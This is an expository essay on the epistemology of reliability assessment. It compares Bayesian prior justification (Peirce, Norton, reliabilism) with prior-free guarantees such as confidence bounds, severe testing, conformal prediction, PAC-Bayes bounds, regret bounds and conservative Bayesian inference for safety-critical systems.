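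On this view, Anna's prior is her considered opinion, so she does not have to regard it as arbitrary, and she would need a reason to replace it with Peter's. This seems a fair answer to the charge that sticking to one's own prior is pointless. It concedes de Canson's main claim, since Anna is endorsing her prior, but denies that she has to justify doing so to anyone.

This defence rejects demands about pedigree, and Stewart and Sterkenburg point out in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability* that anyone who does so must also give up two common answers to the problem of choosing priors. One, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, is that rational people with the same information must have the same credences. Anna's and Peter's current credences would then be acceptable only if both came from a shared prior. The other relies on merging of opinions, which is guaranteed only for priors that agree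 on what has probability zero. If we require all rational people to choose from a group of such priors, we are again judging current credences by their origin. Stewart and Sterkenburg do not themselves advocate giving up pedigree. They think the position that best fits that choice is closer to that of Savage, who accepted that honest people may disagree without any error in reasoning or failure of communication.

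Peirce also expected inquirers to be ready to abandon their beliefs when experience went against them. Conditionalisation only partly meets this demand. It can lower Anna's credence in the lower failure probability, but it never leads her to reconsider how she planned to respond to each possible test result. Stewart and Sterkenburg report that Levi accused Savage and de Finetti of a kind of dogmatism because they allowed people to change their credences only by conditionalising. Levi allowed people to revise such plans if they had good reason. An assessor who does so needs some standard for a good revision, and conditionalisation does not provide one.

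The Peircean defence works best for one person thinking alone. A manager who has to act on Anna's and Peter's reports has real doubt about which prior to use, so even by Peirce's standard the choice needs a justification.

### Local facts as a source of warrant

Norton, who argued that no calculus of induction can supply a neutral starting point, denies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that there are any universal rules of induction, including probabilistic ones. He holds that facts about a domain justify the inductive inferences made in it. For example, conservation of energy justifies our confidence that the next proposed perpetual motion machine will fail, so we do not need a general rule about extending past failures.

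A Bayesian can use this idea without accepting the whole theory. Suppose that a failure probability of 0.002 could arise only from one faulty component, and that inspectors have checked that component and found no fault. Their finding would support a high prior credence in 0.0001. Anna could then give Peter a reason for her 0.9, and he could challenge it by asking how good the inspectors are.

Such questions can go on indefinitely, because any fact that justifies an inference needs support itself, usually from another inductive inference that relies on further facts. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who held a similar view of induction, thought that Hume's sceptical conclusion therefore still held, because present observations alone never support a belief about anything beyond the here and now.

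Norton replies in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the facts of a mature science support one another like the stones of an arch, each of which depends on others above and below it, rather than resting in layers on bare observations. Builders hold up an unfinished arch with scaffolding, and scientists similarly adopt hypotheses provisionally to begin their inferences. They must then go back and find proper support for those hypotheses. In the case of energy, tracing the support leads to James Joule's measurements of the heat that mechanical work produces, then to results in chemistry, electricity and mechanics, all of which scientists have reasons to believe.

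This network contains circles. Since Einstein identified mass with energy, evidence that one is conserved has also been evidence that the other is. Norton argues that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. His example of a harmful circle is Wesley Salmon's story of a psychic who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls make good predictions, a kind of test that almost any method could pass.

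Norton's reply is persuasive for the conservation of energy, which independent experiments could have contradicted in many ways but did not. It is less persuasive for a new kind of system, about which few facts are established. Suppose a developer infers that a system will work in use because the tests represent real use, then cites its expected good behaviour in use as evidence that the tests are representative. The same test record also fits the hypothesis that the system passes tests but fails in use. The circular reasoning therefore can't settle which hypothesis is right, and is harmful by Norton's own standard. Until someone collects independent evidence about use, the claim that the tests are representative remains provisional.

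*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton against a related criticism, describes a challenge from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. He thinks the natural way to attack the theory is through cases where people seem to reason well from experience without knowing any relevant local facts. Most people who trust an entirely unfamiliar machine because of its long clean record will be relying on broad knowledge, for instance that machines rarely change their behaviour without a cause, even though their reasoning might look like an example of what Kelly describes.

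Some readers think the regress can stop sooner. In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels describes the theory as ending it with facts, which, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. This would stop the regress, but a fact about the component that nobody had checked could then license Anna's inference. Norton expects the licensing facts to have inductive support, and a manager would want to see that support before relying on those facts.

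### Reliable priors

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can show this. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* extends this idea to priors. A credence's accuracy in one situation is 1 minus the squared distance between the credence and the truth, and its reliability is its average accuracy over all relevantly similar situations. A prior is justified only if its reliability is high enough, which Beddor suggests means as high as the person can achieve.

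For Anna and Peter, we can count as similar any situation in which someone tests a system of the same kind. If 90% of these systems have the lower failure probability, Anna's prior scores 0.91 and Peter's 0.75. If only half do, Anna's scores 0.59 and Peter's still scores 0.75. The best credence always equals the true share of systems with the lower failure probability. This standard therefore determines who has the better prior, which coherence could not do.

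Beddor applies the standard to the credences a person would have before getting any evidence about the world. No learning process produced these credences, so he judges them by their accuracy alone. He judges later credences by the reliability of the process that updated them. Since Anna's and Peter's opinions about the system already draw on experience, a full assessment would also have to examine how they formed those opinions.

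Beddor's results also support de Canson's objection. If half of similar systems have the lower failure probability, the most reliable response to 1,000 passes is a credence of 0.87, even for someone who began at 0.9. Anna will wrongly expect to do better by ending at 0.98. Conditionalising on one's own prior is the most reliable method only if that prior matches the situations in question well.

This account avoids the regress because Anna's prior is justified as long as the share of similar systems is high, even if she doesn't know the share. It also means that Anna could have the same evidence and the same prior in two industries and be justified in only one, without being able to tell the difference. Philosophers raise the same difficulty with the case of a person systematically deceived by a demon. One possible reply Beddor mentions is that the victim's beliefs are unjustified but blameless.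 Another is that we should judge reliability by normal conditions. Neither reply would help a manager work out which industry Anna is in.

Trying to find out whether a prior is acceptable brings back the problem of induction. In 1984 James van Cleve argued that we can infer from the past success of our inductive inferences that most of them succeed. Norton objects that people's unaided inferences are often poor, and that van Cleve's rule for extending observed proportions fails for most choices of what to observe. He adds that a process's past reliability does not guarantee that it will stay reliable. A reliabilist can answer that beliefs based on van Cleve's argument are still justified if induction is in fact reliable. But this only replaces the condition that your prior is acceptable with the condition that it is reliable.

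Beddor shows how to avoid one kind of circular reasoning. Suppose a program grades the test results, and an assessor wants to check the program's accuracy. The assessor reads "pass", concludes that the system passed, and counts this as a case where the program was right. After 1,000 repetitions, the program seems to have a perfect record. Beddor discusses the same mistake with a driver who checks a fuel gauge only against itself. Conditionalisation prevents this mistake, because the only evidence is the readings. A broken program that marks everything as a pass would have produced those readings with probability 1, so they cannot raise the probability that the program works relative to the probability that it is broken in this way.

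### What a conditional justification gives the decision-maker

The manager who has to choose between Anna's report and Peter's can use their calculations without accepting either conclusion. Since the record multiplies the odds by 6.7, anyone whose prior credence in the lower failure probability was at least 0.74 should end above 0.95 and approve. Anyone who started lower should refuse. The dispute therefore depends on a single number, the prior credence, and Anna and Peter could each change theirs by a fair amount without changing their decisions.

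By the same calculation, about 550 further passes would bring Peter to 0.95 and end the dispute, so if testing is cheap, the manager can order more tests and leave the priors alone. This works because Anna and Peter disagree about a failure probability that the tests measure, not about whether the system behaves differently in use.

Without more tests, the manager needs a prior. Averaging Anna's and Peter's gives 0.7, which leads to a posterior of 0.94 and a refusal. But weighting them equally is also an opinion about how much to trust each person, and trusting Anna slightly more would lead to approval. The manager could instead ask what each prior is based on. Suppose Anna can show that 90 of the developer's last 100 systems had a failure probability near 0.0001 in service, while Peter has only a general feeling of caution. The developer's record is the kind of local fact Norton looks for,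 and it is also evidence that Anna's prior is reliable in Beddor's sense.

A good record may still not cover the case at hand. Peirce discussed an example where we know how many Englishmen survive their first year in Madeira, and how many people with tuberculosis do, but have no figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis. He said that we then do not know what to believe. Stewart and Sterkenburg note that this is a demand for pedigree, at odds with his view that current opinions need no justification. But the manager can reasonably demand pedigree. If 90% of the developer's systems are that reliable but only half of all hospital systems are, and nobody has records of the developer's systems in hospitals, the first figure supports approving the developer's system for a hospital and the second supports refusing it. The manager can use conditionalisation to work out exactly what follows from either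 figure, but not to decide which to start from.

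## Error guarantees that hold for any prior

A manager who can't decide which prior to use may prefer a method that doesn't need one. Classical statistics offers such methods, including significance tests and confidence intervals. They limit how often a procedure leads to a false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

### A confidence bound from a clean record

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests, each with the same failure probability *p*. The chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gets smaller as *p* gets larger. To find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve:

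*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper confidence bound, which is 0.00299 for 1,000 tests. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It takes 2,995 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

Car makers can apply the same reasoning to distance driven. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from the international standard ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than an accepted rate. The test drive has to cover a distance of −ln(0.05) divided by that rate, with no needless braking. If the accepted rate were once per million kilometres, the drive would be about three million kilometres long. The calculation assumes that these events are independent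 and occur at a constant rate, and the test routes have to cover the situations the car will meet in use.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular system. After *k* failures, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is 5%, so one failure in 1,000 tests gives a bound of 0.0047. A system whose true failure probability is 0.004 has a 1.8% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, in which case the testers report a bound of 0.003, which is too low. If it fails at least once, they report 0.0047 or more, which is correct. Whatever the true value of *p*, the procedure gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time.

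These guarantees don't give the probability that a system with a clean record is safe, which also depends on how common safe systems are among those tested. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 10 never fail and 990 have a failure probability of 0.00299, exactly at the limit. If each system takes 1,000 tests, all 10 safe systems pass, and so do about 5% of the others, or about 50. Only about 17% of the systems that pass are therefore safe. The error rate is still as stated, since about 95% of the unsafe systems fail at least one test, but a regulator who was 95% confident in each approved system would be far too confident.

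The result is this bad because the unsafe systems are only just unsafe. If they failed once in every 100 uses, we would expect only 0.04 of the 990 to pass, and almost every system that passed would be safe.

The confidence level is 95%, but an assessor whose prior matches the regulator's mix of systems has a credence of only 0.17. People easily mistake the confidence level for a credence, partly because the uniform prior gave almost the same 95% bound.

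The guarantee is still useful for setting policy. Even if the regulator doesn't know what mix of systems developers will submit, it can know that at most 5% of the unsafe ones are likely to get through.

### Severe testing

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) proposes asking how well a test has probed a claim for errors instead of how probable the claim is, which she thinks is the wrong question. In her view, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and the test had a high probability of giving a less favourable result if the claim were false. That probability is the severity of the test. Mayo (2004) applies the idea to errors, arguing that we have good grounds to think an error is absent if a test did not detect it but very probably would have if it were present.

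If a system passes all *n* tests, the claim that *p* is below some value *b* has severity 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. This is the probability that a system with *p* equal to *b*, the hardest false case to detect, would fail at least one test.

| Claim about *p* after 1,000 passes | Severity |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0.99996 |
| Below 0.003 | 0.95 |
| Below 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Below 0.0001 | 0.10 |

A thousand tests are too few for a regulator who requires fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses, because a system exactly at that limit would pass every test 37% of the time.

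Severity also deals sensibly with systems that pass every test and fail in use. The tests had no chance of catching such a system, so the claim that the system being evaluated is not one of them has passed with zero severity, and a severe tester has to report that the claim is untested. A Bayesian also finds that the tests leave the odds unchanged, but can still report high confidence that the system will work in use if the prior was favourable enough.

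Mayo's main complaint about Bayesian tests concerns selection. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each rival hypothesis makes them. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a system, all exactly at the 0.00299 limit, tests each one 1,000 times and submits one that passes. The likelihoods for the submitted version are the same as if it had been the only one, but the chance of approving an unsafe system has risen from 5% to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), the chance that at least one of the 20 passes. A Bayesian can fairly reply that a reviewer should also consider the other 19 records, because they are evidence about the developer's work. But this requires a prior that connects the versions, while the error rate can be calculated from the number of versions.

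She also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. In an example she takes from her opponents, someone sees a white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The observation refutes the second hypothesis, so the evidence for the first looks overwhelming, but seeing one white swan is hardly a test of whether the figure is 90%, 50% or 30%. Mayo directs this criticism at tests that compare two hypotheses, not at Bayesian inference in general.

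### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson treated the prior as a premise that needs no absolute justification. He argued that examples like the regulator's show classical inference to be "demonstrably unsound". *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reconstructs his argument with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that gives the wrong result 5% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, a classical statistical test seems to support the conclusion that this person is ill, because a healthy person would be very unlikely to test positive. But Bayes' rule gives a probability of illness of only 1.9%.

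Mayo replies that classical statisticians would not use a hypothesis test here. The person is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, so anyone can apply Bayes' rule using that rate. Classical tests are for hypotheses that have no such rate to use as a prior. Dethier agrees, and finds the same distinction in the work of R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of classical statistics. Egon Pearson, another founder, recalled that he and Jerzy Neyman agreed that prior information mattered, but could so rarely put reliable numbers on it that they decided to proceed without it.

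By this standard, the regulator who knows that only 10 of the 1,000 systems are safe should use that figure and conclude that a system with a clean record has a 17% chance of being safe. Nobody has such a figure for the first system of a new kind. The philosopher Peter Achinstein objects that we still want a good reason to believe the claim, and that passing a severe test does not provide one unless it makes the claim probable. Dethier replies that the critics have mostly assumed, without argument, that posterior probabilities are what matters. But he doubts that Mayo's positive arguments will persuade anyone not already sympathetic.

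Achinstein's objection seems strong when the decision is whether to approve a system. If only 1% of submitted systems are safe and the rest are just over the limit, most approvals will be mistakes, whether or not anyone knows the 1% figure. The manager can learn from severity which faults the tests could have caught, but also needs some idea of how likely those faults were.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

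Classical error rates depend on when testers stop. Betschinske and colleagues warn that if a car brakes needlessly before it has covered the required distance, testers can't simply extend the drive, because that would increase the chance of passing an unacceptable system. Similarly, suppose a tester approves a system if it passes its first 1,000 tests. If it fails one of them, the tester continues to 1,584 tests and approves it if there is no second failure. Either rule alone would approve a system with a failure rate at the 0.00299 limit 5% of the time, but using both approves it 7.6% of the time.

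Some tests stay valid however often people look at the results. They use the same idea as Vovk's theorem, in which a gambler bets against a forecaster. To test whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each result, at odds that would be fair if the failure probability were exactly 0.001. One suitable bet multiplies the money by about 1.0009 after a pass and by 0.1 after a failure. If the true failure probability is 0.001 or higher, these bets don't make money on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every result and approve the system as soon as the money reaches $20. This takes 3,327 passes if there are no failures, compared with 2,995 for a test of fixed length, and each failure adds about 2,560 more. The tests don't have to be independent,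 but the method assumes that an unacceptable system has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each new test, whatever happened before. A system that keeps repeating its first result violates this assumption. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter et al., 2024) uses a betting test to detect whether a language model's behaviour has changed after someone modified it.

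### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides an error rate for individual predictions. A developer takes 1,000 past cases with known answers and scores each by how badly the system's prediction fitted the answer. The 951st smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new case, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the returned set contains the true answer with probability at least 951/1001, or just over 95%. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method to remove the less certain claims from a language model's reply until everything left is correct with a chosen probability, such as 80% or 90%. These guarantees are averages over all cases. If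 10% of cases are hard, a 95% guarantee allows the system to miss the true answer in half of the hard cases, provided it never misses in the easy ones.

A similar guarantee applies to a clean test record. If 1,001 results are exchangeable, the probability before testing begins of 1,000 passes followed by a failure is at most 1/1,001 under any prior. Once the 1,000 passes have occurred, the next result can be much more likely to be a failure. In the earlier batch with exactly one defective device, a failure was certain at that point.

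### PAC-Bayes bounds

The confidence bound at the start of this section applies to a system chosen before the tests. In machine learning, developers often use the data to choose among many candidates, some of which will do well on those data by luck. The allowance for luck has to grow with the number of candidates. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points. If the best classifier gets 26% of the points wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 32%. But even a small neural network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, has so many possible settings that the same formula gives a useless upper limit far above 100%.

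PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far training has moved from a starting point. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution π over the candidates. Training then produces another distribution, ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), measures how far ρ is from π. It is the average of ln(ρ/π) under ρ, in units called nats. If training ends with a single candidate whose prior weight was p, the divergence is ln(1/p), so a divergence of 10 nats means that the candidate had a prior weight of about 1 in 22,000.

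One of the tightest versions is due to Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer. If the candidates in ρ make no errors on *n* samples, then with 95% confidence their average true error rate is at most

1 − exp(−[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√*n* / 0.05)] / *n*)

With 10,000 samples, the logarithm inside the brackets is ln 4,000, or 8.3. For a divergence of 10 nats, the expression becomes 1 − exp(−18.3/10,000):

| Divergence from the prior, in nats | Upper limit on the error rate |
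|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |

The 95% again refers to how often the procedure is right over repeated samples, and it holds for any prior fixed before the sample is drawn. For a candidate fixed in advance, a large gap between its error rate on the sample and its true error rate is unlikely. The same is true of the average over candidates weighted by π, because π was also fixed in advance. Training then shifts weight towards candidates that did well on the sample, some of them by luck, and the divergence limits how misleading that shift can be. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to believe that π describes which candidates are likely to be good. If π is poorly chosen, the divergence is large and the bound is loose, but the guarantee still holds.

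The prior still largely determines whether the bound is useful. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for most bounds of this kind, the best obtainable guarantee depends only on how much prior weight goes to candidates with each error rate on the sample. In one example with 500 samples, a prior that divides its weight equally between a candidate that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time gives a bound of 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on a candidate that is wrong 10% of the time gives 0.155. The first prior has the higher average error rate but gives a better bound because half its weight is on the candidate that makes no errors.

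Keeping only the candidates with no errors on 10,000 samples gives a limit of 0.002 if the prior put at least 1/120,000 of its weight on them. Few people could choose such a prior for a large neural network without looking at any data. According to Alquier, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first useful limits for deep networks in 2017, on a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their limits were between 0.16 and 0.22, while the true error rate was about 0.03. Later researchers obtained limits as low as 0.028, with an error rate of about 0.02, by using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the limit.

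Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that such results are usually close to those from training on the first part of the data and testing on the second. Someone who only wants to assess a finished system can therefore use an ordinary test. With 10,000 fresh samples and no failures, the confidence bound is 0.0003, one-sixth of the PAC-Bayes limit for 10 nats. The standard bounds also assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as later cases. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) extends the approach to bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so people can keep checking as data arrive.

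### Regret bounds and meta-induction

Some guarantees require no assumption about how the data arise, and hold even if an opponent picks each result to make the predictions as bad as possible. They compare a predictor with other predictors instead of with the truth. Suppose we have a pool of predictors, each with a starting weight. We predict with their weighted mixture and update the weights by Bayes' rule, as if each predictor were a hypothesis.

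The log loss of a prediction is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Added up over a whole record, this equals −ln of the probability that the predictor gave to the record. As with the universal prior, the mixture gives every record at least *wᵢ* times the probability that predictor *i* gives it, where *wᵢ* is the starting weight of *i*. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of predictor *i* − ln *wᵢ*

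Regret is the mixture's extra loss relative to the best predictor in it. With 1,000 predictors that start with equal weights, regret is never more than ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even after a million results. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method could be certain to succeed, but hoped to show that induction succeeds whenever success is possible. His argument relied on a simple rule that projects the observed frequency, and it convinced few people.

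Gerhard Schurz has built a more ambitious justification of induction on results of this kind. His "meta-inductive" method gives more weight to the accessible prediction methods that have been more successful so far. Since its average loss approaches that of the best accessible method, Schurz argues that it is the optimal choice, and that we can show this by mathematics alone without assuming that nature is uniform. He adds that ordinary inductive methods have so far done better than rivals such as clairvoyance, so by the meta-inductive method, we should rely on induction now. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the optimality proof did not use induction.

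The proof is sound, but a mixture can do almost as well as the best predictor in its pool and still predict badly. Suppose the pool contains two equally weighted predictors, one that always gives a failure probability of 0.001 and one that always gives 0.01. A system passes 1,000 tests and then fails its first 1,000 real uses. The better predictor has a total loss of 4,615 nats, and the mixture has at most 4,616. A predictor that gave every result a probability of 1/2 would have lost only 1,386. Adding that predictor to the pool would reduce the mixture's loss to about 1,387, but would not help anyone foresee the failures.

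Like the guarantees for the universal prior, regret bounds limit only the total loss. The mixture could incur all 6.9 nats on a single catastrophic failure, by assigning that failure a thousandth of the probability that the best predictor did.

Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, gives a related argument without a regret bound. If there is a reliable method for some class of predictions, it must have succeeded so far, so the only known method with a perfect record is the only known candidate. If there is no reliable method, using the one with the perfect record doesn't reduce our chances of predicting correctly. An engineer should therefore design a bridge with Newtonian physics rather than astrology. Huegerich also answers the grue problem. The method "predict a pass until midnight and a failure afterwards" contains a step that has never affected a prediction,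 so the credit for its record belongs to the simpler method, "predict a pass".

This works less well for a system that people have only tested. In the rule "predict a pass in tests and a failure in use", the part about use has never affected a prediction, but neither has the assumption that "predict a pass" also applies to use. Huegerich's argument requires agreement on which past predictions are similar to the new one, and the dispute is about whether tests are similar to use. The argument that there is nothing to lose also depends on having to act on some prediction. A regulator can refuse approval, and loses a great deal by trusting a method that turns out not to work.

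### What takes the place of the prior

These methods avoid having to choose a credence by assuming something else:

| Method | What it limits or measures | Assumption that replaces the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | How often the stated bound is too low | Tests are independent, have the same failure probability as later use, and follow a plan fixed in advance |
| Severe testing | The chance that the tests would have revealed an error | The assessor knows how a faulty system would perform in the tests, and how anyone selected the results |
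| Always-valid test | The chance of ever approving an unacceptable system | An unacceptable system keeps at least the stated chance of failing each new test |
| Conformal prediction | How often the returned answers miss the true one | New cases are exchangeable with the old ones |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The average error rate of the trained predictors | Samples are independent and come from the conditions of use |
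| Regret bound and meta-induction | The extra loss compared with the best method in the pool | At least one method in the pool predicts well |

Testers can make some of these assumptions true by registering a plan in advance, reporting every version they tried, and drawing cases at random when a pool of real uses exists. But with only test data, they can't check that a faulty system would show its fault in the tests, and a clean test record supports a claim about real use only if it would.

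## Claims that hold across a set of priors

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, but rarely enough to specify a whole prior. An engineer might be able to use the record of similar systems to defend a credence of 0.9 that a shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 uses, yet have no view on how to spread the remaining 0.1. Filling that gap with a convenient curve would add beliefs that nobody has defended. The engineer can instead keep every prior consistent with the 0.9 credence, update each one on the test results, and report the lowest resulting credence in the safety claim.

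Reliability researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes four steps. The assessor chooses what to report, works out the likelihood of the test record, turns earlier evidence into constraints on the prior, and looks for the least favourable prior that satisfies them. In robust Bayesian analysis, statisticians use similar mathematics but calculate both the highest and lowest answers to find out how much the choice of prior matters.

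### A credence that tests cannot raise

In the simplest version of the method, the assessor asserts only a credence θ that the failure probability *p* is at most *b*, the bound in the safety claim. This version fails because the lowest posterior credence in the claim, across all priors consistent with that assertion, is still θ after any number of passes.

To prove this, recall that the chance of *n* independent passes, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls as *p* rises. Every value of *p* up to *b* gives the clean record a probability of at least (1 − *b*)ⁿ, and every value above *b* gives it less. So, whatever the rest of the prior looks like,

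P(*p* ≤ *b* and *n* passes) ≥ θ(1 − *b*)ⁿ

P(*p* > *b* and *n* passes) ≤ (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ

Dividing one by the other shows that the posterior odds on the claim are at least θ/(1 − θ), the same as the prior odds. The clean record therefore can't lower the credence below θ. But it doesn't guarantee an increase of any particular size, because one permitted prior puts probability θ exactly at *b* and the rest just above it. If θ = 0.5 and the two values are 0.001 and 0.0010001, for example, a million passes would raise the credence only to 0.525. Moving the values closer together makes the increase as small as we like.

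Philosophers call this kind of stalemate belief inertia. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with someone who starts with every possible opinion about the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. The first red ball rules out the opinion that red is impossible, and more red balls rule out nothing else. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of sets of priors, sees this simply as the result of starting with no opinion. Susanna Rinard argues that total imprecision is not a real state of mind, so the sets that cause inertia should not arise. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) also describes complete ignorance as rare among investigators. These answers don't quite cover the case above, where the assessor started with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and still learned nothing.

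Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia by using a smaller set of priors. For pass/fail tests, it is equivalent to applying Carnap's rule with a fixed λ and every possible initial chance of failure, so before testing, the chance that the next use fails could be anything between 0 and 1. After *n* passes, it is at most λ/(*n* + λ), which is about 0.001 for λ = 1 and 1,000 passes. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that this is called near-ignorance because the assessor has no opinion about the next result but does have one about the underlying chances. That opinion comes from restricting the set to priors from one mathematical family with λ fixed.

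Even a tiny chance of scoring error can remove this ability to learn. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) concerns quantities that nobody observes directly, which often include test results. Suppose the program that scores the tests has a one-in-a-million chance of recording a failure as a pass. A clean record is then possible, though extremely improbable, even for a system that always fails. The set includes priors that assign a probability as close to 1 as we like to the system always failing. For any given record, some of these priors still yield a probability close to 1 after updating, so the highest probability of failure on the next use stays at 1.

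### What one further belief buys

The remedy is to assert something stricter than the claim itself. Let θ now be the credence that *p* is at most ε, where ε is well below *b*. Credence between ε and *b* would only help the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. It puts θ at ε, where a good system is least likely to pass, and the rest just above *b*, where a bad system is most likely to pass. The worst posterior for "*p* is at most *b*" is therefore

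θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version, which allows for failures during testing, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. For a clean record, the search through infinitely many priors comes down to comparing two failure probabilities. With *b* = 0.001 and ε = 0.00001, the results are:

| Credence θ that *p* is at most 0.00001 | Worst credence that *p* is at most 0.001, after 1,000 passes | After 3,000 passes | Passes needed to reach 0.95 |
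|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 5,191 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2,973 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 755 |

The stricter belief helps because an assessor can use tests to distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, but not two values on either side of the same bound. If ε were 0.0009 instead, an assessor with θ = 0.5 would need about 29,400 passes to reach 0.95. Lowering ε further gains little, since even an assessor with a credence of 0.5 that the system never fails would need 2,943 passes.

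The method gives no support to any claim stricter than ε. Some permitted prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, so the lowest posterior probability that *p* is below ε is zero, however many tests are run. The assessor must therefore already have some confidence in a failure rate lower than the one they want to show. If that lower rate is 1 in 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests give almost no evidence for it, so the confidence has to come from another source.

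### The limits that led to the method

Littlewood and Strigini had already shown the need for such beliefs in 1993, when they examined how much anyone could demonstrate about software that must almost never fail. In their analysis, as under the uniform prior, an observer with no prior opinion gives a program that has not yet failed an even chance of running for as long again. To reach a median time to failure of a billion hours, this observer would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who requires a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing.

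Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. In data from one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

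They also considered combining a clean test record with evidence about how the developers built the software. The combination would justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more, because the evidence about development methods was weak. They concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme requirements for systems that rely on complex software.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their 1993 paper and complained that people often credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because how much one can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that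 judges the test results is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B. They said that if they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence in claims, and that they now saw advantages in estimating the probability that software contains no relevant faults.

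### Credit for possibly having no faults

The probability that a system has no faults is especially useful for systems with long lives. Someone who wants to be 90% sure that a system will complete 10,000 independent demands without failure must either show that it fails on no more than about 1 demand in 100,000 or be 90% confident that it has no faults. That 90% confidence would apply equally to a million demands. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) develop this idea in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, where a fault means one that could cause a dangerous failure in the intended use.

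Their assessor has a credence *F* that the system is free of faults and says nothing about how often it fails otherwise. They prove that the worst prior puts the remaining credence on a single failure probability *q*. After *n* passes, the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed is then

[*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The guarantee is weakest at an intermediate value of *q*, because a single pass would prove the system fault-free if *q* were 1, and a faulty system would hardly ever fail if *q* were almost 0. With *F* = 0.5, 1,000 passes and 1,000 further uses, that value is about 0.0009, and the chance that all the further uses succeed is at least 83%. With *F* = 0.9, that chance is at least 97%. The three conventional priors compared earlier gave between 50% and 95% for the same record, with no stated belief to explain the difference. As the period of future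 use gets longer, the guarantee falls towards *F*, because a fixed number of tests provides less and less evidence about a distant future.

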